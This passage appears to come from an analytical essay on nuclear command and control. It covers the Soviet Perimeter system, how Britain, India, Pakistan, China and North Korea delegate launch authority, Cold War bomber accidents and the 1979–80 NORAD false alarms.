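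Because somebody had to switch Perimeter on, it could help only if the leaders saw a crisis coming. An attack without warning while the system was off would kill the people who could have turned it on. Leaving it on permanently would solve this problem but give up the strongest protection against a false launch in peacetime.

### Did Perimeter let leaders wait?

Yarynich saw Perimeter as a safeguard. He told Thompson in *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*, "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military." A leader warned of incoming missiles can switch Perimeter on and wait, instead of having to fire at once or risk never firing. If the warning is false, no bombs fall and nothing is launched, but if it is true, retaliation will follow even if he dies.

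This argument is good as far as it goes, and it resembles one made for pre-delegation in the United States. How much Perimeter added depends on what Soviet leaders would have done without it. If they would have fired on warning, as Beudot believes, it may have removed a serious danger. If Podvig is right, they already planned to wait for explosions and felt little pressure to use their missiles before losing them. One Soviet document he cites assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these would destroy 80 targets in the United States. Perimeter would then have made an existing plan more believable to the people who had to follow it, which could still matter a great deal when a frightened leader had to decide whether to trust that plan.

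No Soviet leader is known to have held back because Perimeter existed. It wasn't yet on duty during the best-known Soviet false alarm, in September 1983. Switching Perimeter on feels much less drastic than launching missiles, so leaders might do it early in a crisis and leave it on for days. They would be less likely to start a war with a hasty order, but every extra day would add to the risk that the sensors, cables or crew would fail.

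### A deterrent that nobody announced

Like pre-delegation, Perimeter could deter an attack only if the enemy at least suspected it existed, but the Soviet Union kept it secret. Yarynich told Hoffman that the secrecy was utter stupidity, and Belyakov's proposal to notify the enemy shows that at least one Soviet official had also seen the problem.

The secrecy seems to have been fairly effective. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) reports that former CIA director James Woolsey, when Thompson described the system to him, replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." An American planner who didn't know about Perimeter could have believed that killing the leaders in Moscow would prevent retaliation. If that planner had persuaded a president to try it, the system would have failed to prevent the attack and then made the outcome far worse.

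The Soviets may have kept Perimeter secret because publicity would have helped the Americans look for the bunker, the antenna and the command rockets. Announcing during a crisis that the system was on could also have looked like preparation for a first strike. But leaders could have disclosed that the system existed without saying where it was, and that would have been enough to discourage a decapitation strike.

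### The officers in the bunker

Yarynich's safeguard moved the launch decision from the country's leaders to a handful of duty officers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising Thompson's article, describes a single man with a launch button. The Daily Kos account describes three or four men, which fits better with Hoffman's "handful". Either way, whoever was on duty that day would take over from the whole chain of command.

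The officers would have better evidence of an attack than a leader looking at a radar warning, because the explosions would already have happened. But nobody could tell them who had attacked, whether the attack was deliberate, or whether a surviving minister was trying to arrange a ceasefire.

Hoffman thought a well-drilled crew would naturally push the button if the checklist was complete. Yarynich hoped otherwise, calling the crew a "last layer of sanity", and wondered what the point of firing would be if half the globe had already been wiped out. When Thompson (2009) asked what he would do alone in the bunker, Yarynich said, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

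His answer is honest, but it undermines one half of his case. Leaders could safely wait only if they were sure the crew would retaliate, but the crew had to be capable of refusing to serve as a safeguard. Training could make the officers more likely to launch or more likely to refuse. If they always followed the checklist, retaliation would be more certain, and Yarynich's system would differ little in practice from the one Blair described in 1993.

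### The American rockets

The United States also built rockets to broadcast launch orders, the Emergency Rocket Communications System. These sent orders to crews, who still had to act on them, whereas the Soviet rockets could launch the missiles directly. The United States also had seismic and radiation sensors around the world to detect nuclear tests and explosions, but it never combined them with the rockets into a system that would retaliate by itself. Thompson's article, reposted in part in Lovegood (2009), *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, attributes this to a fear of accidents and of "the one mistake that could end it all".

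The Americans did not necessarily keep tighter control overall. Blair called pre-delegation the American version of the doomsday machine, with "less technical gadgetry but more distribution of launching authority". After 1968 the American generals could choose a limited response, while Perimeter, by Blair's account, would launch a massive salvo. But those generals could have faked an order at any time, while the bunker crew apparently needed the General Staff to activate the system first.

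### Is it still working?

Perimeter probably still exists in some form, but the public evidence is thin and much of it is old. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending lavishly to modernize it. In 2009, Yarynich said it was continually being upgraded, though he wasn't sure what the launch control looked like by then. Thompson, also in 2009, thought it was still in place but on lower alert.

In the most careful recent assessment, a paper of February 2025, Podvig allows that Russian procedures may now differ somewhat from Soviet ones. He thinks the basic operations have stayed the same, because Russia still has the geography that made the Soviet Union prefer to wait. In its published nuclear doctrine, Russia has since 2020 reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way. In 2024 the government extended this to a massive launch of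 aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig points out that such statements may be meant to make an attacker less certain, and don't prove that Russia would prefer to fire on warning.

Statements by Russian politicians are weaker evidence still. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, alluded to the "Dead Hand" on social media as a threat during a quarrel with Donald Trump. He did not say whether the system was switched on or who would have to agree before it fired. Soviet leaders had made such threats long before they could back them up. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev said, "our rockets will fire automatically," when the first Soviet intercontinental missile was not yet operational.

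## Why did nuclear states choose differently?

A British missile submarine carries everything its crew needs to fire its missiles without a code from London. For decades, China stored its warheads apart from its missiles and planned to join the two only very late in a war, even after a nuclear attack had hit the country. Yet both countries wanted nuclear weapons mainly for retaliation. Political scientists have several explanations for differences like this, and the cases support some of them much better than others.

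In *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, Arceneaux sorts states by when leaders give their forces the ability to fire nuclear weapons. Under delegative command, crews have this ability in peacetime. Under what he calls conditional command, leaders keep the weapons in pieces or locked up until a crisis begins, then quickly pass them to the forces. Under assertive command, leaders withhold the ability to fire until late in a crisis, perhaps after heavy fighting.

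### What the rival explanations predict

Feaver set out his explanation in *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*, an article from the winter of 1992–93. Reliable data on the newer nuclear states were scarce, so he reasoned from general principles and called for others to test his conclusions later. He made two predictions.

The first explanation is about trust. Feaver expected a government to delegate control of nuclear weapons if it had a strong, fairly independent military that stayed out of politics. He expected it to keep control if the country had a history of coups, or if its leaders had taken extraordinary steps to keep officers in line. If a president already fears his generals, he won't want to give them nuclear weapons.

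Second, a government should delegate if it believes its weapons must be ready at very short notice. That depends partly on geography and arsenal size, because a country with few weapons, little territory and a nuclear-armed neighbour could lose its whole arsenal in one strike.

A government may be short of time and also afraid of its generals, and Feaver's two predictions then conflict. Arceneaux tries to solve this by asking three questions in a fixed order:

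1. Does the state face a nearby enemy with far stronger conventional forces?
2. Do its rulers face a serious domestic threat, such as a coup or an armed revolt?
3. If the answer to both is no, how much freedom do the armed forces have to run their own affairs?

A state that faces only a strong enemy delegates in peacetime. If it also faces a domestic threat, its rulers delegate early in a crisis, because they need the weapons to be usable quickly but don't dare leave them usable in normal times. A state that faces only a domestic threat delegates late. A state with neither problem delegates in peacetime if its armed forces are used to autonomy, and late if civilians control them tightly.

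The third question rests on a theory that military organizations want money, independence and control over operations, so officers will prefer to have custody of the weapons. Taken alone, the theory predicts looser control wherever officers have more political power. Arceneaux made roughly that argument about South Asia in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (2015), before he developed the full set of questions.

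Narang puts more weight on what a state wants its weapons for. If it threatens to use them first against an invading army, they must be usable on a battlefield where messages may not get through, so it has to delegate control of them early. If it plans only to retaliate, it can wait. Some states have wanted nuclear weapons mainly to alarm an ally into helping them. South Africa, which had six bombs, planned to show them to Western officials or test one if it was losing a war. A state like this has to ready a weapon during a conflict, early enough for help to arrive, but may never need to give its military the ability to fire it.

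For the countries that follow, the explanations predict different things:

- On Feaver's argument about trust, Britain and India should delegate and Pakistan should not.
- On his argument about time, India and Pakistan should both delegate, since each has a nuclear-armed enemy next door.
- Arceneaux's questions give delegation in peacetime for Britain, early in a crisis for Pakistan and North Korea, and late for India.
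- Narang's argument about strategy gives early delegation for Pakistan and North Korea, and late delegation for India, China and (if strategy were all that mattered) Britain.

### Britain's submarines and the letters of last resort

Britain has kept missile submarines continuously on patrol since 1969. Official policy is that only the Prime Minister can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. But the Prime Minister may be dead or out of reach, so each new one writes a "letter of last resort", which is kept in a safe aboard every missile submarine. It tells the commander what to do if he can't communicate with the political leadership.

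Unlike Eisenhower's instructions to his generals, these letters can keep the decision to retaliate in civilian hands. If the letter orders the captain to retaliate, or forbids it, he only has to carry out a decision that an elected person has already made. If it leaves the choice to him, it is full pre-delegation. In both cases, no coded lock stops a crew that agrees to ignore the letter.

Britain's Ministry of Defence defended the lack of locks in November 2007, saying that so many people had to act together to launch a missile that safeguards like permissive action links were "not relevant" on submarines. Members of the Royal Navy had argued that its officers should simply be trusted. The United States had earlier tried to share its locks with Britain, and Arceneaux finds it telling that even such a close ally declined.

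Britain's habit of trusting officers predates its nuclear-armed submarines. In 1948 civilian leaders asked the chiefs of staff to study how the armed services should take on nuclear weapons, and the study committee consisted entirely of senior officers. The Royal Air Force received custody of all the components, although it stored the nuclear cores and bomb casings in separate compounds. In 1954 the chiefs told Bomber Command that it could mobilize its nuclear force before receiving civilian authorization. A review in the early 1960s confirmed that only the Prime Minister could authorize use, but made sure that officers could still fire if the political leadership failed.

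Arceneaux uses his third question to explain Britain's choice. The English Channel and the NATO armies stood between Britain and Soviet ground forces, nobody expected a coup, and civilians had long left operational planning to the military. Feaver's argument about trust leads to the same conclusion.

Time pressure explains Britain's delegation less well, even though the bomber crews practised getting airborne within a four-minute warning. Arceneaux points out that the Air Force could already act alone before British officials feared a surprise attack on the bombers, and that Britain kept delegating after the Soviet Union collapsed. A crew on a hidden submarine also has little reason to hurry.

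Getting a code to a submerged submarine is also difficult, which the American Navy had cited as a reason against locks. This difficulty would apply to any government, whatever its history with its officers. It's impossible to tell from Britain alone whether trust in officers or the difficulty of radio contact matters more, since Britain had both reasons to delegate.

Strategy alone does not explain Britain's choice. Arceneaux notes that Britain and India both plan to use nuclear weapons only late in a conflict, but in peacetime Britain gives its military the ability to use them and India does not. Narang himself counts Britain among the states that delegate in peacetime, and attributes this to confidence in its procedures and people. That is reasonable, but it means the explanation depends on trust as well as strategy.

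### India, where Feaver's predictions failed

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons openly in 1998, about five years after Feaver's article, so he couldn't have shaped his predictions to fit their command systems. This makes the two countries an unusually fair test. Arceneaux chose India as a case that Feaver's predictions should easily fit. The Indian military had not attempted a coup since independence in 1947, and India had nuclear-armed rivals on two borders. Feaver predicted that each of these conditions would favour delegation.

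India kept its nuclear weapons under civilian control. Its 1999 draft doctrine reserved the release of nuclear weapons to "the highest political level", meaning the Prime Minister or a designated successor. Until at least the mid-2000s, the civilian atomic energy department held the nuclear cores, a civilian defence research agency held the triggers and detonators, and the military had only the missiles and aircraft. An officer would have needed parts from both agencies to fire a nuclear weapon without permission.

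To get a weapon ready in India, crews must arm it, disperse it, join it to its missile or aircraft and release it to military control. Arceneaux writes that each of these four steps needs direct authorization from the Prime Minister's office. Crews also appear to need a code at the end. The army, navy and air force take turns running the command that operates the missiles, so none of them can dominate it. Many of its commanders move to another post afterwards, so they have a strong reason not to quarrel with civilians. Verghese Koithara, a retired vice admiral, wrote that keeping the military at such a distance had no parallel in the history of nuclear weapons.

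Another retired admiral, Arun Prakash, told Arceneaux that civilians did this because they feared that access to nuclear weapons would give officers too much power at home.

This arrangement works well on land. But India is now relying more on missiles in sealed canisters with the warhead already attached, and its submarines carry only missiles of this kind. Two agencies can't keep the core and the detonator in separate vaults if both are on a submarine. Officials and officers whom Arceneaux interviewed in 2019 expected codes and procedures to replace physical separation. Arvind Gupta, a former deputy national security adviser, called civilian oversight a "guiding principle" that would remain. Narang wrote the same year that India might in effect delegate launch authority to a submarine's crew as soon as it sailed.

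They may disagree about whether the crew will need something from shore before it can fire. If it does, India has the American Navy's old worry about whether the message would get through. If it doesn't, India will have given its navy an ability it long denied its army, which would suggest that the problem of reaching submarines can override even a very strong distrust of officers.

### Pakistan, where control loosens in a crisis

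The army has taken over Pakistan's government four times, so Feaver's argument about trust predicts tight control, which is roughly what Pakistan has in peacetime. Crews keep the nuclear cores apart from the detonators, and the warheads apart from the missiles. Khalid Kidwai, who ran the military-led division in charge of the arsenal from 2000 to 2013, has said the weapons need twelve-digit codes. After the scientist A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology abroad, Pakistan began screening everyone in the programme every two years.

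These controls are much easier to undo than India's. Analysts think the weapon parts are within ten kilometres of each other, and perhaps at the same site. Technical teams on the bases can probably bypass the locks. Mahmud Durrani, a retired general, suggested in 2004 that bases held the codes and that lower-ranking officers could assemble them on their commanders' orders. Feroz Hassan Khan, a former official in Kidwai's division, wrote that the people holding the weapons must be able to launch even if no orders arrive. Pakistan seems to have designed its locks to stop a thief or a rogue officer in peacetime without stopping a commander who is cut off in wartime.

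Pakistani officials cite India's army as the reason. Between 1998 and the late 2010s, India's military spending averaged about $44 billion a year and Pakistan's about $8 billion. Khan told Arceneaux that an Indian invasion would break through within a week or two. India had also developed plans to respond to Pakistani-supported terrorist attacks by quickly seizing small areas of territory. Pakistan responded with the Nasr, a short-range nuclear missile, which Kidwai said in 2015 was meant to close off any "space for conventional war".

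A missile like the Nasr is useful only if its crew can fire before tanks overrun it. Narang therefore expects Pakistan to give field commanders the ability to fire it early in a conflict, possibly as soon as Pakistan detects the Indian Army mobilizing. He warns that Pakistan would then have ten red lines instead of one, because each brigadier with a Nasr battery who couldn't reach his superiors would have to judge for himself whether the country was about to fall.

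Pakistan also turned down American locks because, according to Arceneaux, it feared they would include a way for the United States to disable the weapons. With a foreign-supplied lock, the weapons might therefore fail the "always" requirement even if the right code arrived.

### Can Feaver's argument be rescued?

Feaver was wrong about India and half right about Pakistan. Reconsidering which states count as stable can partly save his argument. He classed a state as volatile if its leaders had taken extraordinary steps to control the military. After independence, India's leaders abolished the post of commander-in-chief and put a civilian ministry between themselves and the officers. Until 2019 they refused to appoint one senior officer over all three services, because they feared a united military. If these steps count as extraordinary, India is a volatile state whose civilians distrust officers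 and keep the bombs away from them, as Feaver would expect.

In Pakistan the army controls the weapons in practice, even when a civilian chairs the committee. A general who lets a brigadier fire them is delegating within the army rather than to a rival institution. So people may well delegate to those they trust, but the absence of coups is a poor measure of that trust.

Reclassifying countries after seeing the result makes it too easy to save an explanation, because almost any explanation can then fit two of them. The outcomes also depend on classification. Arceneaux described Pakistan as strongly delegative in 2015 and only later moved it to his new conditional category. The later description fits the separated parts better, but a critic could say that he changed both the explanation and the thing it had to explain.

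### China's stored warheads

In China, every nuclear operation is under the authority of the chairman of the Central Military Commission, the body through which the Communist Party commands the armed forces. A political commissar oversees each store of warheads and releases them to missile units only on orders from the Party's leaders. Arceneaux cites two specialists on the Chinese military, John Lewis and Xue Litai, who wrote that a launch automatically aborts if any step fails verification.

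Chinese missile units reportedly practise attaching warheads to missiles and firing them as if a nuclear attack had already hit the country. Narang sees this as a deliberate choice to accept retaliation that is slow and less than certain. China would rather risk its force failing to fire than give units the ability to launch before they are ordered to. He suggests that the Party's relations with the military and the lack of any conventional threat to the country's existence may explain this.

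China doesn't fit the argument about time well. For decades it kept its warheads separate from its missiles, even though it had a small arsenal and faced enemies with thousands of warheads, which should have put it under great pressure to keep its weapons ready.

China may be moving away from keeping its warheads separate from its missiles. In 2020 the U.S. Defense Department treated China's interest in building more missile silos as a sign that it was considering launch on warning, or launch under attack. A missile that has to launch within minutes must already have its warhead attached, so China would have to give up the separation that stopped missile crews from firing on their own. Its leaders could still keep the decision for themselves, for instance by using codes, but they would have only minutes to decide and would depend on sensors that might be wrong.

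In February 2023 Arceneaux still described China's control as highly assertive and expected China to ready its weapons only late in a crisis. He and the Defense Department may both be right, since a state can treat missiles in silos differently from mobile ones. But if China does adopt a policy of launching under attack, its earlier restraint will seem slightly less principled. It may have accepted a weak ability to retaliate partly because it couldn't yet afford a better one.

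### North Korea's automatic strike

A 2013 North Korean law allowed the use of nuclear weapons only on a final order from the supreme commander. A new law in September 2022 again gave Kim Jong Un "all decisive powers" over them, but it also provided for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangered the nuclear command system.

A strike can be "automatic" without a machine deciding to launch it. Officers with standing orders to fire if they lost contact with Kim could also satisfy the law, as could a system like Perimeter. In either case, Kim keeps the decision while he is alive and in contact, and gives it up only if an attack kills him or cuts him off.

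The likely reason is North Korea's fear of decapitation. In 2017 South Korea was planning a "decapitation unit" to frighten the North's leaders. North Korea's communications may also be very poor. Narang mentions a rumour that they originally ran over the mobile phone network, which an enemy would probably jam at once. Three years before the law, he wrote that it would not be irrational for Kim to delegate very quickly in a crisis or to adopt a "dead-hand strategy".

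The Soviet leaders kept Perimeter secret, but Kim announced his arrangement, so it can help deter an attack. He could get much of that deterrence without building anything, though, and nobody outside North Korea can check whether he has.

Arceneaux predicted that North Korea would have conditional command, and the little evidence available fits. A Party committee probably holds the warheads in peacetime, there is no sign of coded locks, and state media say the weapons must be ready to fire at any moment. Most of this comes from official statements and foreign analysts' inferences, so it is a weak test of the prediction.

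### Do states trade control for assured retaliation?

The table compares the five countries with the two superpowers. For arrangements that may still exist, it uses specialists' descriptions from between 2019 and 2023. Governments can change these arrangements without announcing it.

| State | Threat its leaders saw | Control they gave up | Control they kept | Did they take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
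| United States | A surprise attack that killed the President; a Soviet invasion of Western Europe | Some commanders could fire if they couldn't reach the President | Written limits; coded locks on weapons in Europe | Partly: Johnson narrowed the orders in 1968, and later changes are mostly secret |
| Soviet Union | An American strike that destroyed Moscow | Duty officers could order retaliation through Perimeter | The system stayed off until leaders switched it on | No public sign of it |
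| Britain | A Soviet nuclear attack | Submarine crews can fire without a code | The Prime Minister's letter; a launch needs many people | Not when the Soviet Union collapsed |
| Pakistan | An Indian invasion | Field commanders can probably fire once a crisis is under way | Separated parts and codes in peacetime | They would have to after every crisis; they also tightened peacetime security |
| India | A nuclear attack by Pakistan or China | Separation of warheads from missiles, for canister missiles and at sea | The Prime Minister's approval at every step; codes | No, control was loosening in 2019 |
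| China | A nuclear attack by a stronger power | Very little for decades; missiles in silos may need warheads attached | Leaders release warheads very late | No, any change was towards faster launch |
| North Korea | An attack that killed Kim or cut him off | An automatic strike if the command system is in danger | Kim's sole authority while he is in contact | No, the 2022 law went further than the 2013 one |

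The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain fit the claim fairly well. All three gave up some control so that they could still retaliate if their leaders were killed. North Korea also fits if its law describes a real procedure.

Pakistan loosened control for a different purpose. Its leaders want India to believe that Pakistan could respond to a tank invasion by using nuclear weapons first. American pre-delegation in Europe served partly the same purpose, as did France's during the Cold War, when it gave its First Army the ability to use short-range nuclear weapons against a Soviet advance. Fear of losing a conventional war gave these governments a reason to loosen control, apart from any fear of a nuclear first strike.

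India and China are the clearest counterexamples. Both wanted to be able to retaliate, but for a long time both accepted a real chance that they couldn't. South Africa went further and planned to get an ally's help instead of retaliating. So the claim can't be a general rule about nuclear states. It is more plausible that leaders give up control if they think they could quickly lose everything and if they trust, or belong to, the organization that would receive control.

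None of the seven gave up all control, and what they did give up came with conditions, such as a lost connection or a crisis that leaders had already recognized. But they seem to have found control harder to take back than to give up. Britain is the best evidence for this, because the control arrangements on its submarines stayed the same after 1991 even though the threat had shrunk enormously. The American changes of 1968 are evidence against it, and there may have been other reversals that nobody has made public.

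All of this rests on very few countries, and they didn't choose independently. Britain planned its nuclear forces alongside the United States, Pakistan arranged its command with India in mind, and the superpowers watched each other. The witnesses also have an interest in what people believe about these systems. Kidwai, for instance, called nuclear security in Pakistan "a non-issue", but we would expect the former head of the programme to say that whether or not it was true.

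Arceneaux reports that his three questions correctly predict nine cases out of ten, but the outcomes were already known. The questions divide states into five groups, and someone who knew how each state behaved could assign every group its most common outcome. That person would be wrong only where two states in the same group behaved differently. The result is therefore less impressive than it seems when compared with random guessing, which would get nine or more right only about once in 2,800 attempts if each of his three types of command were equally likely.

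Arceneaux had reasons for his answers and didn't just fit them to the countries. But the real test would be a state whose command system became known only after he had predicted it. Feaver made a prediction like that about India, and it was wrong.

### Better forces and communications instead of looser control

A government that fears losing its ability to retaliate can protect it without giving up control, by buying weapons that are harder to destroy or communications that are harder to cut. An example with invented figures shows how these choices interact.

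Retaliation needs a weapon that survives and someone able to fire it. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the weapons survive an attack and a 50 per cent chance that the leaders can still send an order. If the two are independent, the chance of retaliation under central control is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 per cent. If crews can fire without an order, the chance rises to 20 per cent. If the government instead keeps central control but hides the weapons well enough that they have a 90 per cent chance of surviving, the chance of retaliation rises to 45 per cent.

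So better forces help more than delegation does here, but they also make delegation more tempting. Letting crews act alone adds 10 percentage points when the weapons are easy to destroy and 45 when they are well hidden, because the order to fire is then the weak point. This fits Britain, which bought about the most survivable weapons available and then let the crews fire without a code.

Better communications can replace delegation. If the leaders' chance of getting an order through also rises to 90 per cent, retaliation under central control has an 81 per cent chance of working. Letting crews act alone would add only 9 percentage points, which a government might well decide isn't worth the risk.

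The example also shows a gap in the argument that vulnerable arsenals lead to delegation. Delegating authority does little if the enemy destroys the missile before its crew can fire. For delegation to help, a state with vulnerable weapons has to let its commanders act early, when they are least certain of what is happening. A Pakistani battery commander near the front may have less than an hour to act, while a submarine captain can wait for days.

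India and China both worked on their command systems. According to Arceneaux, India prepared safe places for the people who can order a launch and tried to define in advance how authority would pass from one to another. Narang thinks China must have invested heavily in communications that would work after a nuclear attack, though nobody can fully test such a system before a nuclear war.

Narang also finds that the states with the best communications delegate either earliest or latest. The United States and Britain delegated in peacetime because they were confident in their people and procedures, and China delegates very late because it is confident that its orders will get through. States with poor communications, such as North Korea, have less choice. They can keep control and risk losing the ability to retaliate, or delegate early in a crisis, and Narang expects them to delegate.

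## How often did each side of the dilemma fail?

No country is known to have had an accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonation. Nuclear weapons have also never failed to fire when leaders ordered retaliation, but only because no government has ever given that order. The record therefore consists of partial failures, such as bombs that went through most of their arming steps in a crash and warning screens that showed missiles nobody had fired. The evidence for the "always" side is mainly test scores, and the American government keeps most of its scores secret.

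### Three bomber crashes

In the 1960s the Strategic Air Command kept some B-52 bombers in the air around the clock with nuclear bombs on board, so that a surprise attack on their bases could not destroy them all. This made retaliation more certain, but if one of these bombers crashed, it would be carrying complete nuclear weapons.

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of one of these bombers failed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out as the aircraft broke apart. Each had an arming pin that the crew could pull out from the cockpit with a cord. The pin had to move sideways to come out, so that an accident would not remove it, but the twisting of the bomb bay pulled it anyway. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a Sandia review of what happened to one of the bombs. Its generator supplied power, its pressure switches operated, its parachute opened and its timer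 ran, just as they would have over a Soviet target. When the bomb hit the ground, it sent the signal to fire. Only a switch that the crew controlled from the cockpit, and had left on "safe", prevented a nuclear explosion.

The other bomb stayed safe for different reasons, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). Its parachute did not open, so the timer never started the high-voltage battery. Its switch was the same type that had kept the first bomb from detonating, but this one failed when the impact turned it to "armed". The impact also broke the contacts inside, so the switch could not have passed a current.

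In a film for Sandia's staff, engineers mention about thirty other incidents in which this type of switch had operated by accident. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2013) cites a memo by Parker Jones of Sandia, who counted three of the bomb's four safety devices as failed. At a January 1963 meeting where he argued against pre-delegation, Robert McNamara brought up the crash and said that a nuclear explosion had been avoided "by the slightest margin of chance".

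In January 1966 another B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker above Palomares in Spain, killing seven crew members. The ordinary explosive in some of the B-52's bombs went off without causing a nuclear explosion, so the design met the safety rules. But the explosions scattered plutonium over the countryside, a risk the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission had warned of in 1958. One bomb fell into the Mediterranean and was not recovered for several months.

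Two years later a B-52 crashed on the ice near Thule in Greenland. Its four bombs broke up and spread radioactive debris, again without a nuclear explosion. The Strategic Air Command always kept a bomber over Thule to watch the early-warning radar, so that if the radar went silent, the crew could tell headquarters whether an attack had destroyed it. A nuclear accident close to the base could have silenced both the radar and the bomber, and headquarters might well have concluded that a Soviet attack had begun. Sandia had warned in 1959 that an accident might be mistaken for "the opening round of an unannounced nuclear war". The Pentagon stopped the round-the-clock flights only after this crash, seven years after Goldsboro.

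Donnell counts 32 American accidents that burned or detonated a weapon's ordinary explosive or caused radioactive contamination. None produced even a partial nuclear explosion. Lesser mishaps were much more common. Blair mentions a document listing at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968.

### Missiles that nobody had fired

American missile warnings go to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on the continent. In 1960 echoes from the moon set off a missile warning at its new radar in Greenland, but officers quickly recognized the warning as false. Early on 3 October 1979 the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, a White House military assistant, about an apparent submarine missile launch off the coast of Oregon, which was also a false alarm. Odom called the experience "chilling" and said it made him wonder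 how to use the four or five minutes that seemed to remain (National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022)).

A worse alarm followed on 9 November. Software that simulated a full Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning display, and the same picture appeared at the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command. Ten fighters took off. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says that the President's airborne command post also took off, without him, but Blair cites a crew member who remembered that it only taxied. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

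One of these alarms nearly reached Carter. Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to say that the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning the President when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to 9 November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The figure of 2,200 fits June better, because that month's fault put 2s where there should have been zeros.

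*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the June incidents almost minute by minute. To check that the circuits worked, NORAD's computer constantly sent the other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, which was normally zero. A faulty chip that cost less than fifty cents began inserting 2s into that number.

At 2.25 a.m. on 3 June the Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Two minutes after the first reading, the duty officer ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD reported a minute later that no sensor had detected anything, and the crews soon shut the engines down. But false numbers kept appearing on displays, including a count of 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed.

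At 2.49 the Pentagon's duty officer escalated the alert to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders. By then, according to a Senate report, all the command posts were convinced that the data were wrong. The report said the conference was meant to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation much too generous, because the conference itself set off further military steps. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off two minutes later.

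NORAD then tried to reproduce the fault, and on 6 June it came back. In a memo to Brzezinski that day, published as The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), Odom reported that the false information was almost identical and that some bomber crews had again started their engines. The Strategic Air Command kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the other centres had formally ended theirs.

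In September 1983 the Soviet system reported missiles, apparently five of them. The officer on duty, Colonel Stanislav Petrov, seems to have reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, though Podvig cautions that the real story is more complicated. Relations were very bad that year. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reported that a secret American review in 1990 concluded the United States might have inadvertently put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

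### Why launch under attack made false alarms dangerous

If a country waits for warheads to land before it responds, a false alarm ends when nothing explodes. Under a policy of launch under attack, leaders give up this check and have to decide from the warning alone.

A single warning is poor evidence of an attack. Suppose a country has one serious false alarm a year and can expect a real surprise attack once in a thousand years. Any particular alarm is then about a thousand times more likely to be false than real. If a second warning system confirms the attack, and it wrongly confirms only one in a thousand false alarms, the odds are still only about even. Even that assumes the two systems can't share a fault. In June 1980, displays at several command centres showed missiles, but the missile counts all came from the same computer at NORAD, so the agreement between displays added no evidence.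 The satellites and radars provided independent evidence, and they showed no missiles.

Officials also have very little time to judge whether an alarm is real. American satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of missiles from the Soviet Union, and less for those from submarines. The alarm of 3 June formally ended after 32 minutes, although NORAD had given the right answer after three.

The Carter administration nevertheless put a launch-under-attack option into the American war plan in the late 1970s. Defense Secretary Harold Brown supported it because he thought Soviet planners would be less tempted to attack the missile silos if the silos might be empty when the warheads arrived. Odom argued for removing it in the autumn of 1979, around the time of his telephone call. He wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough", and that the American missiles would mostly hit Soviet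 silos that were already empty (National Security Archive (2019)). The option stayed in the plan, and Reagan later directed that the United States should not rely on it irrevocably, but should leave Soviet planners uncertain.

Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, stresses the difference between having this option and having a policy of using it. He is right that no president committed himself to launching on warning, but a war plan can make one choice much easier than another. Blair says that planners assigned the most critical Soviet targets to missiles that would survive only if launched before the attack landed. If a president had waited, much of his plan would no longer have worked. General Lee Butler, who later commanded the strategic forces, said the system was built to drive the president "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack".

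The danger of the Soviet alarm of 1983 depends on whether Soviet forces were ready to launch on warning, which specialists still dispute. If Podvig is right that they would have waited for the first explosions, the leaders would probably have held their fire even if Petrov had passed on the warning. His judgement mattered much more if the forces were ready to launch on warning, as Blair believes.

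### How American planners score the "always" side

Crews can rehearse nearly every step of a launch without starting a war. The Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analysed calls for flight tests to begin, if feasible, with a practice launch message, to test the crew as well as the missile. If this isn't practical, testers can split the mission into phases and score each one separately. Twice a year, Minuteman crews also simulate a launch, turning their keys without any missile leaving its silo.

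Each service uses tests like these to estimate how likely its crews are to receive a valid order and carry it out in time. The services choose their own methods, subject to Strategic Command's approval. One may average recent results while another counts every test since the programme began, so a submarine crew's figure is hard to compare with a missile crew's. The figures are secret.

The instruction's thresholds of 99 per cent (satisfactory) and 96 per cent (the lowest acceptable) apply only to the backup radio link from launch-control aircraft to the silos, which testers check in exercises called Giant Ball. A score below 96 per cent therefore wouldn't mean that missile crews were cut off. The instruction contains no guidance on how a bad score should change the estimate for the crews.

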